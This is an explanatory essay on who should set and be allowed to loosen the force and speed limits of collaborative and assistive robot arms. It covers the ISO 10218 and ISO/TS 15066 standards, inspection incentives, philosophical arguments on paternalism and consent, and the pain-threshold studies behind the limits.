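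DGUV expects the integrator to give the deployer the force and pressure limits for each expected contact, but lets the integrator keep the risk assessment private. OSHA wants the integrator to share the results of the assessment too. OSHA's approach fits deployer control better, because a deployer cannot safely change a limit without knowing what the integrator assumed when setting it.

The business needs to reassess its limits because forces change as joints and brakes wear, and after crashes, repairs, new programs and new parts. DGUV calls for inspections every year and new measurements after a program change or a refit. OSHA suggests checking the safety checksum between inspections, although that would miss a physical change such as a heavier bracket.

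### What the 2025 standard requires

Part 2 of the new standard (ISO, 2025) has a clause on verification and validation, which means checking that the installation meets its specification and is safe for its intended use. The clause has separate subclauses for guards and protective devices, safety function settings, and contact limits. A long annex covers validating power and force limiting. The annex is informative, so integrators who claim to follow the standard have to validate the application but can use another method.

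The standard gives less guidance on what happens after a change, and its contents list has no clause on reassessment. Nelson Shea explains that the deployer should receive a handbook covering the installation's intended use, range of motion and setup. The deployer then at least knows which use the integrator intended. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the third part of the US national standard covers risk assessment by businesses that use robots. DGUV points out that Germany's industrial safety ordinance in any case requires deployers to have a documented risk assessment of the workplace and regular inspections.

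ISO's separate specification for the measurements, ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023), covers test methods and the characteristics of the measuring devices, but not how to identify contact hazards. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object (peak pressure)*, a protocol from an EU-funded robot-safety project, warns that the risk assessment has to come before the test. If the team doesn't think of a worker reaching under the gripper for a dropped bracket, it won't measure that contact, and the file will look complete without it.

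Teams can easily miss a contact like this. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) notes that hazard analysis relies on experience, expert knowledge and simple tools such as checklists. The researchers built six simulated robot workplaces, planted a safety flaw in each, and had a virtual worker try to get hurt. In one scene, the worker reached through an opening meant for feeding in parts. When the virtual worker learned from its earlier attempts, it missed the planted hazard in one of 60 runs, compared with seven when it moved at random. The simulation cannot replace an assessment, and a person still has to judge which of the hazards it finds are realistic, but it could give a small team a second check before anyone installs the robot.

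### Whether competent assessors agree

If deployers are to set limits, two competent assessors looking at the same workbench should reach roughly the same answer. The most direct evidence that they might not is in *ISO/TS 15066* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022), a paper about the specification of that name. The paper considers a robot that strikes a hand resting on a hard surface and then pulls back at once, as many collaborative arms do.

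The specification defines quasi-static contact in one place as contact with a body part that cannot move away, and elsewhere adds that the force must last for an extended time. A brief blow to a trapped hand meets only the first definition. It isn't clearly transient contact either, because in transient contact the hand can recoil. Kirschner and colleagues found five ways to assess such a blow. Three use the specification's formula for turning a force limit into a speed limit, and two rely on measurement alone.

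| How the assessor treats the blow | Force limit for the hand | Speed allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Transient; the hand is free to move and weighs 0.6 kg | 280 N | 1.25 to 1.29 m/s |
| Transient; the hand cannot move | 280 N | 0.28 to 0.40 m/s |
| As above, with the robot's effective mass calculated for its posture | 280 N | 0.55 m/s (one robot only) |
| Quasi-static | 140 N | Whatever passes a test |
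| Trapped hand, but short enough for the transient limit | 280 N | Whatever passes a test |

The speeds are for a UR10e, a Kuka, a Techman and a Franka Emika, all commercial arms. The choice between the first two rows changes the UR10e's speed limit from 0.28 to 1.25 metres a second, a factor of about four and a half, even though the robot, the task and the force limit stay the same.

The team then tested the calculated speeds with a measuring device. They skipped the fastest row because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the device's limit. At the seemingly cautious speeds in the second row, five of the eight measured forces still exceeded 280 newtons, and the highest was 427. The speeds in the third row, calculated with a more realistic figure for the robot's mass, still produced forces of 347 and 413 newtons. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that assessors should not use the formula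 for this kind of contact.

They compared possible readings and did not survey working assessors, so the results show how far two assessments could diverge but not how often they do. At least one reading has been used professionally, though. They quote a 2017 white paper from the testing company TÜV Austria that treats contact as transient if it lasts no more than half a second and the person can then withdraw. They also judged that a 2020 draft of the new Part 2 only partly clarified the definitions. The final version still uses "quasi-static" and "transient" in the title of its annex on limits.

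Measurement removes much of this disagreement. An assessor who picked the fastest speed from the table would discover the mistake when the arm hit the test device. But a test can't show whether to compare the result with 140 or 280 newtons. Svarny and colleagues found that which limit applies depends partly on the robot. In their tests, the UR10e bounced off the gauge, while the Kuka arm kept pressing and oscillating. At one position in the UR10e's workspace, the safe speed was 0.16 metres a second under the 140-newton limit and 0.36 under the 280-newton limit.

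The instruments add a smaller error. DGUV's *Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021) reports that devices from different makers typically differed by 5% to 10% in the maximum force they showed for the same load. At 140 newtons, that is a difference of 7 to 14 newtons, enough to change the result in a borderline case. The specification's stiffness values for these devices came from a literature survey, and *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) points out that nobody had verified them by experiment. Two assessors using identical springs could therefore get the same reading and both be wrong about the force on a real hand.

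Research on machines other than robots suggests that the result of a risk assessment depends heavily on the method. Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah (2012) applied 31 risk estimation tools to the same 20 hazardous situations and got different levels of risk from different tools. In *Machine safety evaluation in small metal working facilities*, three raters used the same detailed scorecard on 59 machines in four workshops. Their agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.84 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that assessors can agree fairly well when they all use one precise method, which supports the case for site assessment but also means that somebody other than the deployer should choose the method.

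### The deployer's interest in speed

Disagreement between honest assessors would matter less if they set limits too strict as often as too loose. The main objection to deployer control is that deployers will err toward loose limits, because they gain when the robot moves faster, while workers bear the harm when it moves too fast. People who profit from a risk that falls on others tend to take too much of it.

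The deployer gains from a faster robot only when the worker has to wait for it. Suppose she spends nine seconds bolting each bracket and one second waiting for the next. Removing the wait would raise output from 360 to 400 brackets an hour. If the arm arrives before she is ready, a faster arm gains the business nothing. In both cases, deployers have another reason to cut corners, because measuring safe speeds takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part. For three points and two body parts, they estimated 5.2 hours, not counting pressure measurements or changes to the robot's path. A business that changes its gripper every week would lose much of a working day each time, so it may skip the new assessment without deciding to accept more risk.

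The employer also bears some of the harm. If the arm breaks a worker's wrist, her employer loses a trained employee for weeks and probably has to stop the line, but it loses almost nothing if the arm bruises her forearm twice a week. The objection is therefore strongest for minor, repeated contact, which is much of what the limits for collaborative applications are meant to control.

The claim that employers take too much risk describes a tendency, and plenty of employers resist it. Some owners work at the same bench as their staff. OSHA also observes that workers sometimes press to restart a machine quickly, so the pressure does not come only from management. But a deployer can get a loose limit without being reckless or disabling a safeguard, by asking for an assessor who prefers the 280-newton reading. Defenders of deployer control therefore need some outside constraint that makes a loose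 limit expensive or difficult.

### Liability, premiums, inspectors and works councils

Liability gives a business a reason to prevent injuries, because it must pay for them, but this incentive is weaker when the injured person is its own employee. In the United States, workers' compensation pays injured employees regardless of fault, and in return they generally cannot sue their employer for negligence. Germany's statutory accident insurance works in a similar way. An injured worker may still be able to sue the robot's manufacturer or the integrator, so an employer that raised the limit may be the party best protected from a lawsuit.

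Insurance premiums could discourage unsafe limits, mainly at large companies. The insurer pays for injuries and can charge a dangerous employer more, so a large manufacturer with hundreds of robots will pay a higher premium if its record is poor. A workshop with twelve employees may go ten years without a serious injury whether its limits are tight or loose, so the insurer can learn very little from its record. American insurers generally don't adjust premiums to the claims record of the smallest employers. Bruises that never lead to a claim don't affect anyone's premium.

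Insurers can also act before an injury. The German accident insurers that DGUV represents write guidance, employ their own inspectors and pay for the treatment of injured workers, so they have the knowledge and a financial reason to insist on measurements. This is probably the best version of the insurance reply, but it depends on a kind of insurer that many countries lack.

Inspection works best when there are records to check. OSHA's manual lists what a periodic validation should review, including the risk assessment, safety settings and contact test results, and an inspector can ask for all of these. Without test results, an inspector watching the arm cannot tell whether it would press on a hand with 130 newtons or 200. Labour inspectorates also have far more workplaces than they can visit, and the production manager may change the settings several times before an inspector arrives.

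Works councils and safety representatives are on site every day, and the people they represent bear the risk. A German works council has a right of co-determination over workplace health and safety rules, so it could insist that nobody raise a limit without a new measurement. In Britain, employers must consult union safety representatives, who can inspect the workplace but have no veto. Both need access to the test results and someone who can interpret them. They may also face workers who want the output bonus, or agency workers who do not expect to stay long enough to complain.

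All four replies are weakest in small firms. German employees can elect a works council in a business with as few as five permanent staff, but most small firms have none. Few have a safety engineer or a force gauge. Yet Nelson Shea warns about businesses that assemble their own installations without realising that Part 2 applies to them, and that warning fits small firms particularly well. In the scorecard study, the raters largely agreed about the machines in the four small workshops, finding that many fell short of current standards.

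In a workshop like that, the owner may have bought the arm, chosen the gripper, written the risk assessment and set the password. OSHA tells employers that it is not enough to trust the integrator or just look the robot over, but here the owner is both employer and integrator. If the owner raises the force limit on a busy afternoon, the only other person likely to notice is the worker at the bench.

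## The case for letting the person at risk decide

A worker beside a robot arm might want a higher limit. Perhaps she has worked with the arm for two years, it has knocked her hand a few times without injuring it, and she is tired of waiting for it. Since the hand is hers, she can reasonably ask why a standards committee or her employer should decide how hard a knock she may accept. A disabled woman with a robot arm mounted on her wheelchair can ask the same question, and she has more at stake because she depends on the arm to eat, drink and open doors.

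The case for letting the person at risk decide goes back to the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held in *On Liberty* that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to someone else. He wrote that "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments behind this view. The first is that people generally know their own interests best and care about them most, so officials who interfere will often get it wrong. The second is that choosing for oneself is part of being an independent person, however the choice turns out. An engineer with a force gauge may know better than the worker what 300 newtons would do to her wrist, which would undermine the first argument but not the second.

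People differ widely in how much force it takes to hurt them, so any single limit will be stricter than some of them need. They also differ in what they would gain from a looser one. Suppose the wheelchair arm has a default speed limit of 0.1 metres a second and carries a fork 60 centimetres from plate to mouth and then back. Each mouthful takes 12 seconds of travel, so a meal of 50 mouthfuls takes ten minutes of travel. Doubling the speed would save five minutes a meal, or about 90 hours a year at three meals a day. People who can lift a fork unaided don't need permission to eat at a normal speed. She may also want the arm to press harder, to scratch an itch through a jumper or push open a heavy door.

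Disability advocates call this principle the dignity of risk. Robert Perske (1972) brought the phrase into use with *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (the wording of the time), after visiting services in Sweden and Denmark. In Örebro he watched a 19-year-old man with Down's syndrome run a punch press more than three metres high that could have crushed his hand. A foreman there taught deaf lathe workers to watch for breakages that other workers would hear coming. Perske argued that overprotection harms people's dignity and development, and wrote of "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk*, by the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland Thomson (2022), interprets the risk he defended as the exercise of autonomy.

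Perske counted no injuries, so his visits don't establish how safe those workshops were. He also asked only that disabled workers run the risks normal in their industry, on the same machines as everyone else, which is less than the phrase suggests. For the woman with the wheelchair arm, that standard would justify roughly the risk other people accept when they feed themselves with a metal fork or shoulder a door open, but not an arm that could break her jaw.

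### Four premises

The individual's case rests on four premises:

- The risk falls on the person who chooses it.
- That person understands the risk.
- The choice is free.
- The person can undo it.

If all four are true, nobody else has a good enough reason to overrule the choice.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains why it matters who bears a risk. Standard risk analysis multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and compares the total with the benefits, so a large enough gain for one person can justify endangering another. Hansson objects that this ignores whether people take a risk themselves or impose it on others. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions and asks what could override it. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed would be too strict, because it would stop nearly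 all driving. He settles on a rule that allows exposure only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A woman who speeds up her own robot arm in an empty flat doesn't need this justification, but she does once somebody else is within reach, because she is then imposing a risk on them as well as taking one herself.

The conditions about understanding and freedom come mainly from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he calls a person's acceptance of a risk fully voluntary only if they know all the relevant facts and face no coercive pressure. He says excitement, alcohol and immature judgement each make a choice less voluntary. He also lists what a sensible person would weigh: how likely and how serious the harm is, how likely taking the risk is to achieve their goal, how much that goal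 is worth to them, and whether there is a safer way. An engineer can estimate most of this for the wheelchair arm, but only the woman can judge what 90 hours a year are worth to her. That is a good reason to let her decide once she has seen the engineer's figures.

Feinberg borrows Mill's example of a person stepping onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If he has heard the warning and still wants to cross, Mill would let him. Philosophers call this position soft paternalism. It allows blocking a choice only when the choice is not voluntary enough, or while someone finds out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrules even fully voluntary choices for the person's own good. A robot that delays a user's request for more force until she has read a warning is softly paternalistic. If it refuses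 whatever she says, and the refusal protects only her, that is hard paternalism.

Mill did not make this a condition of every risky choice, since he would let an informed pedestrian cross an unsafe bridge and risk drowning. But he would not enforce a contract by which people sell themselves into slavery, because it gives up all their later freedom. Dworkin points out that Mill also doubted people's judgement when they decide irrevocably now what will be best for them in the distant future. Another reason for the condition is that anyone can misjudge whether a choice was voluntary. Feinberg argues in *Harm to Self* (1986) that a choice must be more voluntary when the risk is greater, and more voluntary still when the harm would be irrevocable, because nobody could correct a misjudgement afterwards. Dworkin similarly suggests that rational people would accept some restrictions on dangerous,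 irreversible decisions as a form of insurance.

The woman can return the robot's speed to its default in seconds, but she may not recover from an injury it has already caused, such as a damaged eye. Her case is therefore strongest when the worst likely injury is one that heals, such as a bruised lip. The more permanent the possible injury, the more important it is to be sure that she understood it and chose freely.

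### The premises in five cases

A competent adult who lives alone with an assistive arm comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The main doubt is whether she understands the risk, because few people know what 150 newtons feels like. Feinberg distinguishes knowing a danger as a fact from appreciating it, and feeling the arm press on her forearm at the proposed setting would teach her more than reading a number on a screen. If the manufacturer is worried about her face, Dworkin's principle of the least restrictive alternative favours slowing the arm near her head and allowing more freedom elsewhere. Dworkin also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. He wrote for legislators, but a manufacturer that refuses every increase has similar power over her daily life and ought to give its reasons. Her choice doesn't cover the carer who comes in each morning to help her dress.

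A parent who speeds up a home robot while a toddler is in the room imposes the risk on the toddler. A gripper travelling 80 centimetres above the floor passes an adult at about hip height and a two-year-old at about face height. Parents impose other risks on children, for instance by driving them to nursery, but the child benefits from the drive and gains very little from a kitchen that is tidy ten minutes sooner. Parental authority is also a weak justification. Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see the sense in them, which justifies protecting a child but not exposing one to risk for the parent's convenience. The parent may still run the robot fast when the child is out, but European machinery law exempts private individuals, so it will not enforce that distinction.

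A day worker on a factory line may think carefully before raising a robot arm's speed limit, but he can consent only for himself. The setting stays in place for the night worker, who did not choose the risk and may not know about it until the arm moves faster than she expects. The safety checksum would alert her to the change only if she remembered the old code. The day worker could argue that they share both the risk and the benefit, an exchange Hansson allows. That might be true if they share a bonus, but if she earns a flat hourly wage, she risks being bruised without gaining anything from the faster arm.

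Suppose a care-home resident with dementia tells the staff that the robot is too slow. They should take her complaint seriously. Feinberg argues that even substantially nonvoluntary choices deserve protection unless there is good reason to think them dangerous. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 ties capacity to the particular decision and does not treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity. Staff can safely let the robot bring her tea faster along an empty corridor. They should be much more careful about letting a robot arm press harder when it washes her, because old skin tears easily and she may not be able to report pain.

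Her wishes from before her illness also matter. When a person's earlier and later wishes conflict, Feinberg asks which choice is more voluntary and better reflects the person's settled disposition. If she always set her own robot arm to move fast, that is evidence of what she prefers, but poor evidence of what her body can now tolerate. If she has forgotten agreeing to a fast arm, it may also frighten her every time it moves. A faster robot saves the home staff time, so someone other than the manager should confirm that the preference is hers.

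A worker whose bonus depends on output may fully understand the risk and bear most of it herself, but she may not be choosing freely. Feinberg discusses a prisoner nine years into a fifty-year sentence who can have it cut to ten years by joining a dangerous medical experiment. His agreement may be voluntary if we take his imprisonment as given, but he has hardly any choice compared with someone living an ordinary life. A bonus is a much milder pressure. A well-paid technician who wants extra holiday money can turn it down, but an agency worker who needs it for the rent would find that harder. An employer could not easily tell these two workers apart and would have little reason to try.

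### Why employees cannot waive the duty of care

Under workplace law, a worker's consent generally does not release the employer from responsibility for safety. The EU's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989 on the introduction of measures* (1989), usually called the framework directive, requires workers to look after their own safety and that of others as far as possible, in line with their training and instructions, and not to change safety devices arbitrarily. But Article 5 makes the employer responsible for safety "in every aspect related to the work". The workers' obligations do not affect this responsibility, and hiring an outside safety consultant does not discharge it. The directive has no clause about waivers, but the employer's duty doesn't depend on the worker's agreement, so it would still apply if a worker signed a form accepting a faster robot arm.

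Employers once had more success with consent as a defence. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a crane swung stones over the head of a man drilling rock, and one of them fell on him. The House of Lords held that he had not agreed to bear the risk just by continuing to work when he knew about the danger. The decision still allowed the defence where a worker had really consented, but many later safety statutes exclude it altogether. Dworkin lists that exclusion among his examples of paternalistic laws.

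Dworkin also takes from Mill a justification that isn't paternalistic. In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill imagined that all workers would be better off with a nine-hour day than a ten-hour one, but that any worker who went home after nine hours while the others stayed would lose pay or the job. A law limiting everyone's hours would then carry out the workers' own judgement, which they could not act on individually.

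The same thing can happen with robot limits. Suppose two workers can each earn a bonus of 2 euros an hour by running the arm fast, and each would give up 1 euro an hour to avoid the bruises. If only one of them speeds up, she is 1 euro an hour ahead, while the other looks slow and risks losing her contract. If both speed up, the employer can make the faster pace the new target and drop the bonus. Each is then 1 euro an hour worse off than if both had refused, but a worker who refuses alone still risks her contract. A duty that neither worker can waive protects them from competing to accept danger.

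This argument depends on what workers want. If nearly all of them would prefer the faster arm and the money even after the target had moved, the rule would no longer reflect their judgement, and its defenders would have to justify it on paternalistic grounds. The argument also doesn't determine how many newtons the limit should be. A strong union could get the same result by negotiating a limit for everyone.

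### The libertarian reply

Libertarians think a worker should be free to accept an occasional bruise in return for 2 euros an hour. In *Libertarianism and Legal Paternalism*, Hospers (1980) writes that libertarians would generally accept only laws against harming others, not laws that protect people from themselves or require them to help others. On this view, the worker has the arrangement she prefers, and cancelling it makes her poorer. Dworkin's *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011) examines the principle that people cannot be wrongfully harmed by conduct to which they have fully consented. By that principle, the employer has not wronged her.

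Other jobs seem to support the libertarian view that workers should decide which risks to take. Roofers and deep-sea fishermen do dangerous work, and some of them earn more because of it. A strict safety limit can also hurt a worker if her employer responds by fencing off the robot and automating her part of the job.

A roofer's employer must still provide fall protection and cannot pay extra to leave it out, which weakens the comparison with roofers. Full consent is also a demanding standard, because the worker would need the contact test results for her bench, which even her employer may not have. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg adds that when people risk their own safety and get hurt, others must either pay for their care or watch them suffer. This objection matters for an injury as serious as a crushed hand, but hardly at all for a bruised forearm.

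One can accept all of Mill's argument about the worker and still regulate her employer, even if the employer claims to be defending her liberty. Her right to risk her own hand does not give someone else the right to run a machine into it for profit. Dworkin does think that laws restricting one person to protect another who could have avoided the harm, which he calls "impure" paternalism, may need stronger reasons than laws that restrict only the person they protect.

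The libertarian reply works best for people who have no employer. A self-employed machinist alone in a locked workshop who raises the force limit on his own robot arm endangers nobody else, and no rival worker has to accept the same risk to keep a job beside the same robot. He is in much the same position as the woman with the wheelchair arm. Some philosophers would not give even these two the final say. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* argues that Feinberg assembled the best available arguments against hard paternalism and that they fail. If Arneson is right, the question becomes whether a restriction would do them more good than harm. The woman would still often get to decide, because outsiders are poor judges of what she gains from a faster arm.

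### Tightening and loosening

The doubts about consent matter much less when somebody wants the robot to be slower or gentler. Slowing the robot for a frightened, tired or confused person will usually delay the work by a few seconds, and anyone can reverse the change later, whereas speeding it up by mistake could result in a lost finger. Feinberg's standard for voluntariness gets stricter as the danger increases, so a request that adds no danger needs almost no checking. The care-home resident who pushes the arm away does not have to pass a capacity test before the arm backs off. The night worker who dislikes the setting she inherited doesn't need the day worker's agreement to lower it.

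The person at risk should always be able to ask for more caution, even where someone else must approve a looser limit. At work, people who ask also need protection against retaliation, because a slower arm may reduce the employer's output. The framework directive already protects workers from penalties for leaving their station when they face serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. An arm that is merely too fast for comfort would rarely meet that description, so a right to slow it down would have to go further than the directive.

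The asymmetry applies only to people who tighten limits on their own behalf. A carer who slows the wheelchair arm because it makes him nervous leaves the woman who eats with it worse off, and this is the overprotection Perske complained about. The carer can reasonably insist on a lower speed only while he is within reach.

A sudden stop is a harder case because it can injure someone even though it looks like the most cautious thing a robot can do. Suppose an arm carrying a full bowl of hot soup at 1 metre a second brakes to a halt in 0.3 seconds. Its average deceleration is 3.3 metres per second squared, about a third of gravity, which would tilt the surface of the soup by roughly 19 degrees even before any sloshing. The soup would spill, possibly over the person who pressed the stop button. A two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride can fall on someone. If an arm has already trapped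 a hand against a table, stopping the arm may leave the hand trapped.

Machines that support a person are the clearest exception, because stopping them or lowering their force limits looks like tightening on a settings screen but can make the person less safe. If a robot helping a man out of a chair stops when he is halfway up, he may not be able to stand or sit back down. Lowering its force limit at that moment could be worse, because the robot might no longer be able to hold him.

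In these examples, the person still has the right to ask for caution, but a lower limit or an immediate stop is not always the cautious response. Machine designers already distinguish between cutting the power at once, braking before cutting it, and stopping with the motors still powered to hold their position. Someone has to work out beforehand which response is safe for each task and each stage of the movement. The soup arm should slow down gradually, and the arm trapping a hand should back away. The man halfway out of his chair should be able to call a halt at any time, and the robot should then support his weight and lower him slowly back into the seat.

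## Whether pain and injury measurements can supply a floor

The worker at the bracket bench and the woman with the wheelchair arm may be willing to accept different knocks from a robot, so a floor that nobody may loosen needs a figure that doesn't depend on personal preference. Measurements of pain and injury are the obvious source. If researchers know how hard a robot can press on a hand before the hand hurts or bruises, a committee can set that figure as a limit that nobody may exceed.

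The committee behind ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification on collaborative robots, had little research to draw on. The German commission KAN had asked the research institute Fraunhofer IFF to review what existed. KAN (2014) reports that the institute searched 245 databases for work published since 1945 and evaluated 1,036 papers, of which only 37 helped to assess the mechanical risks of collaborative robots.

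### The experiments

The University of Mainz ran the first large study for this purpose, funded by the German accident insurers. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the study tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. A machine slowly pressed a small square stamp with rounded edges against 29 points on the body. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) adds that the team measured each point three times and the volunteers pushed a button when they reached their pain threshold. A film on the stamp recorded the pressure.

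Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons, with a tenth of thresholds at or below 9 and another tenth above 26. On the pad of the index finger, the corresponding forces were 58, 35 and 102 newtons. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference. Only 16 of the 12,047 measurements left a bruise, but these affected ten volunteers, or one in ten. The bruises were small, were on the pelvis, thigh or calf, and all came from the second round of measurements onwards.

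The Mainz researchers tested only slow pressing. Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF and physicians from Magdeburg's university added impacts, also with insurers' money. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports about 29,000 observations from 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body. For clamping, the researchers used the same kind of machine as Mainz. For impacts, they swung a weighted pendulum into the volunteer, starting gently and increasing the speed slightly each time until the volunteer said "stop". The pendulum could reach 1.25 metres a second. They set the pain threshold halfway between the last painless impact and the first painful one.

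The team used two contact shapes. An aluminium stamp 14 millimetres square, the same as in Mainz, represented a semi-sharp part of a robot, and a soft foam disc 30 millimetres across represented a blunt one. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles just before a blow. Nobody suffered an injury that the team could see or feel.

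Three studies from Kyung Hee University in South Korea tested only men. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) measured pain thresholds at 15 points on the body in 90 men. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested all 29 points in 40 men in their twenties, with the pressing continued past the first pain until each man could bear no more.

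The third study, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), used a pendulum of about 13 kg on the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. Unlike the Magdeburg team, the researchers left the limb free to move. A narrow wedge generally hurt at lower forces than a broad cylinder, which is a problem for any table that gives one force per body part. Two impacts with the wedge reddened the skin, and none caused a bruise.

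### Measured limits and borrowed ones

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 contains the 2016 limits unchanged. The workshop slides *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) mark the clamping pressures from the volunteer experiments as verified, but not the clamping forces from the literature.

DGUV's *Pain threshold map* says instead that force limits from Mainz also went into the specification, but the figures don't support this. At the index finger pad, 90% of the Mainz force thresholds were at or below 102 newtons, and the specification allows 140.

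The table compares the current clamping limits with those that Behrens and Pliske (2019) proposed in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, the final report on the Magdeburg experiments. Hand values are for the non-dominant hand.

| Point on the body | Current force limit, from literature (N) | Magdeburg force, measured (N) | Current pressure limit, measured in Mainz (N/cm²) | Magdeburg pressure, measured on 11 people (N/cm²) |
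|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| Chewing muscle | 65 | 50 | 110 | 30 |
| Neck muscle | 150 | 60 (estimated) | 140 | 30 (estimated) |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 | 60 | 140 | 40 |
| Palm | 140 | 160 | 260 | 70 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 140 | 190 | 180 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 | 160 | 250 | 80 |
| Shin | 130 | 150 | 220 | 210 |

The borrowed force limits are fairly close to the measured values for the hand and shin, but nearly twice the measured value for the abdomen. The two sets of pressure limits agree on the back of the hand and the shin, where bone lies just under the skin, but differ by a factor of almost four on the palm. This difference is more surprising, because both columns come from volunteers and the two laboratories used the same machine and stamp.

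The forces recorded in the two laboratories were much closer than the pressures, so the difference in pressure may come from how each team calculated it. The film did not cover the stamp's rounded corners, and both teams calculated the missing values. The Magdeburg team started a computer simulation to check this step but ran out of money. Behrens and Pliske write that they don't believe the Mainz limits represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they recommend replacing them. The Korean pressure results support their view because they are closer to Magdeburg's than to Mainz's, but a study of eleven people is weak evidence for overturning a study of a hundred.

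The choice between the two columns affects the permitted force in the bracket job. Behrens and Pliske explain that the permitted force equals the pressure limit times the contact area, up to the force limit. For the palm, it reaches the force limit at 140 ÷ 260, or about 0.5 square centimetres, under the current limits, and at 160 ÷ 70, or about 2.3 square centimetres, under the Magdeburg ones. If the edge of a bracket presses evenly on one square centimetre of the worker's palm, the current limits allow 140 newtons and the Magdeburg limits allow 70.

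For brief impacts, the specification sets limits at twice those for clamping. Behrens and colleagues found that the ratio for blunt contact ranges from 1.1 to 2.7, depending on the body part, so a flat doubling is too cautious for some parts and too generous for others. The current limit for an impact on the palm is 280 newtons, while the Magdeburg figure is 360. For the abdomen, the current limit is 220 newtons and the Magdeburg figure is 80.

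DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says that the standards committees have the new results and will consider them in the next revision. Until then, anyone who takes a floor straight from the standard will use the older values.

### What the 75th percentile means

ISO/TS 15066 describes its pressure limits as the 75th percentile of the values recorded for each body area. It is easy to take this to mean that the limit protects 75% of people from pain, but it means nearly the opposite. Each recorded value is the pressure at which a volunteer first reported pain. If the limit is at the 75th percentile, three-quarters of those values are at or below it. When a robot presses exactly at the limit, about three in four of the volunteers would already have reported pain, and only about one in four would not. (The share is approximate because the researchers measured each person several times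 and pooled the results.)

According to the Mainz figures, contact within the pressure limits can still hurt. Half the pain thresholds measured on the chewing muscle were at or below 66 newtons per square centimetre, where the limit is 110. On the index finger pad, half were at or below 185, and the limit is 270.

A committee that wanted nine in ten thresholds to lie above the limit would use the 10th percentile instead. The limit would then be 34 newtons per square centimetre for the chewing muscle and 84 for the finger pad, each a little under a third of the present limit. The experiments give no reason to prefer one percentile over another. Behrens and Pliske kept the 75th for their proposal because the existing documents use it, and the Korean teams did the same.

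The specification's wording is accurate, but descriptions of it are often looser. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (2026) describes the rule as forbidding a collision that exceeds a person's own pain threshold. The limits can't ensure this for most people. Even specialists can mix up the percentiles. Behrens and colleagues noticed that one Mainz publication gives the same values for the 80th percentile that an earlier report by the same authors gives for the 90th.

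Setting the limits at the 75th percentile is a judgement about how much pain is acceptable at work. It is defensible, because the volunteers stopped at the first slight pain, and a useful machine is worth a second of slight pain once a month. But a worker who has heard that the limits keep the robot below her pain threshold has not been told that anyone made this judgement.

### Who the volunteers were

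Men had higher pain thresholds than women at some of the points tested, so any limit for a mixed group depends on the proportion of men in it. Behrens and colleagues built a statistical model that can calculate limits for any mix of women and men, and they based their proposal on a group that is 70% male. They note that women hold less than 30% of jobs in European manufacturing, so their choice gives women slightly more weight than they would have in a typical factory.

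Wherever the model includes a sex difference, the proposed limit is higher than the same formula would give for a line staffed mostly by women, so it protects women there less well. A committee could just as well use the figure for an all-female group, which would protect everyone a little better and slow the robots a little more.

The model may also miss some differences between men and women. It includes sex only at points where the effect was statistically significant in at least two of the four types of test, and assumes no difference elsewhere. Behrens and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a study needs at least 41 men and 41 women for a 70% chance of detecting the difference. The blunt clamping limits for the hand came from 28 men and 13 women. The team tested no women on the chest muscle, out of respect for their privacy.

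All the volunteers were healthy adults of working age. The Magdeburg physicians excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results. Han and colleagues excluded anyone who was pregnant or had a condition such as diabetes, high blood pressure or asthma. Many people with these conditions work in factories, and DGUV warns that the Mainz results can't readily be applied to people who are ill. Diabetes can also reduce feeling in the hands and feet, so a person with diabetes may not notice pressure that is injuring them.

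These studies included no children, frail people or people in their eighties. That gap matters less for ISO 10218, which covers only working adults, but it becomes serious when a manufacturer uses the figures for a robot in a care home or a kitchen. The Mainz finding that age makes little difference applies only up to age 66. It also concerns when people feel pain, which is a poor guide to how easily an old person's skin tears.

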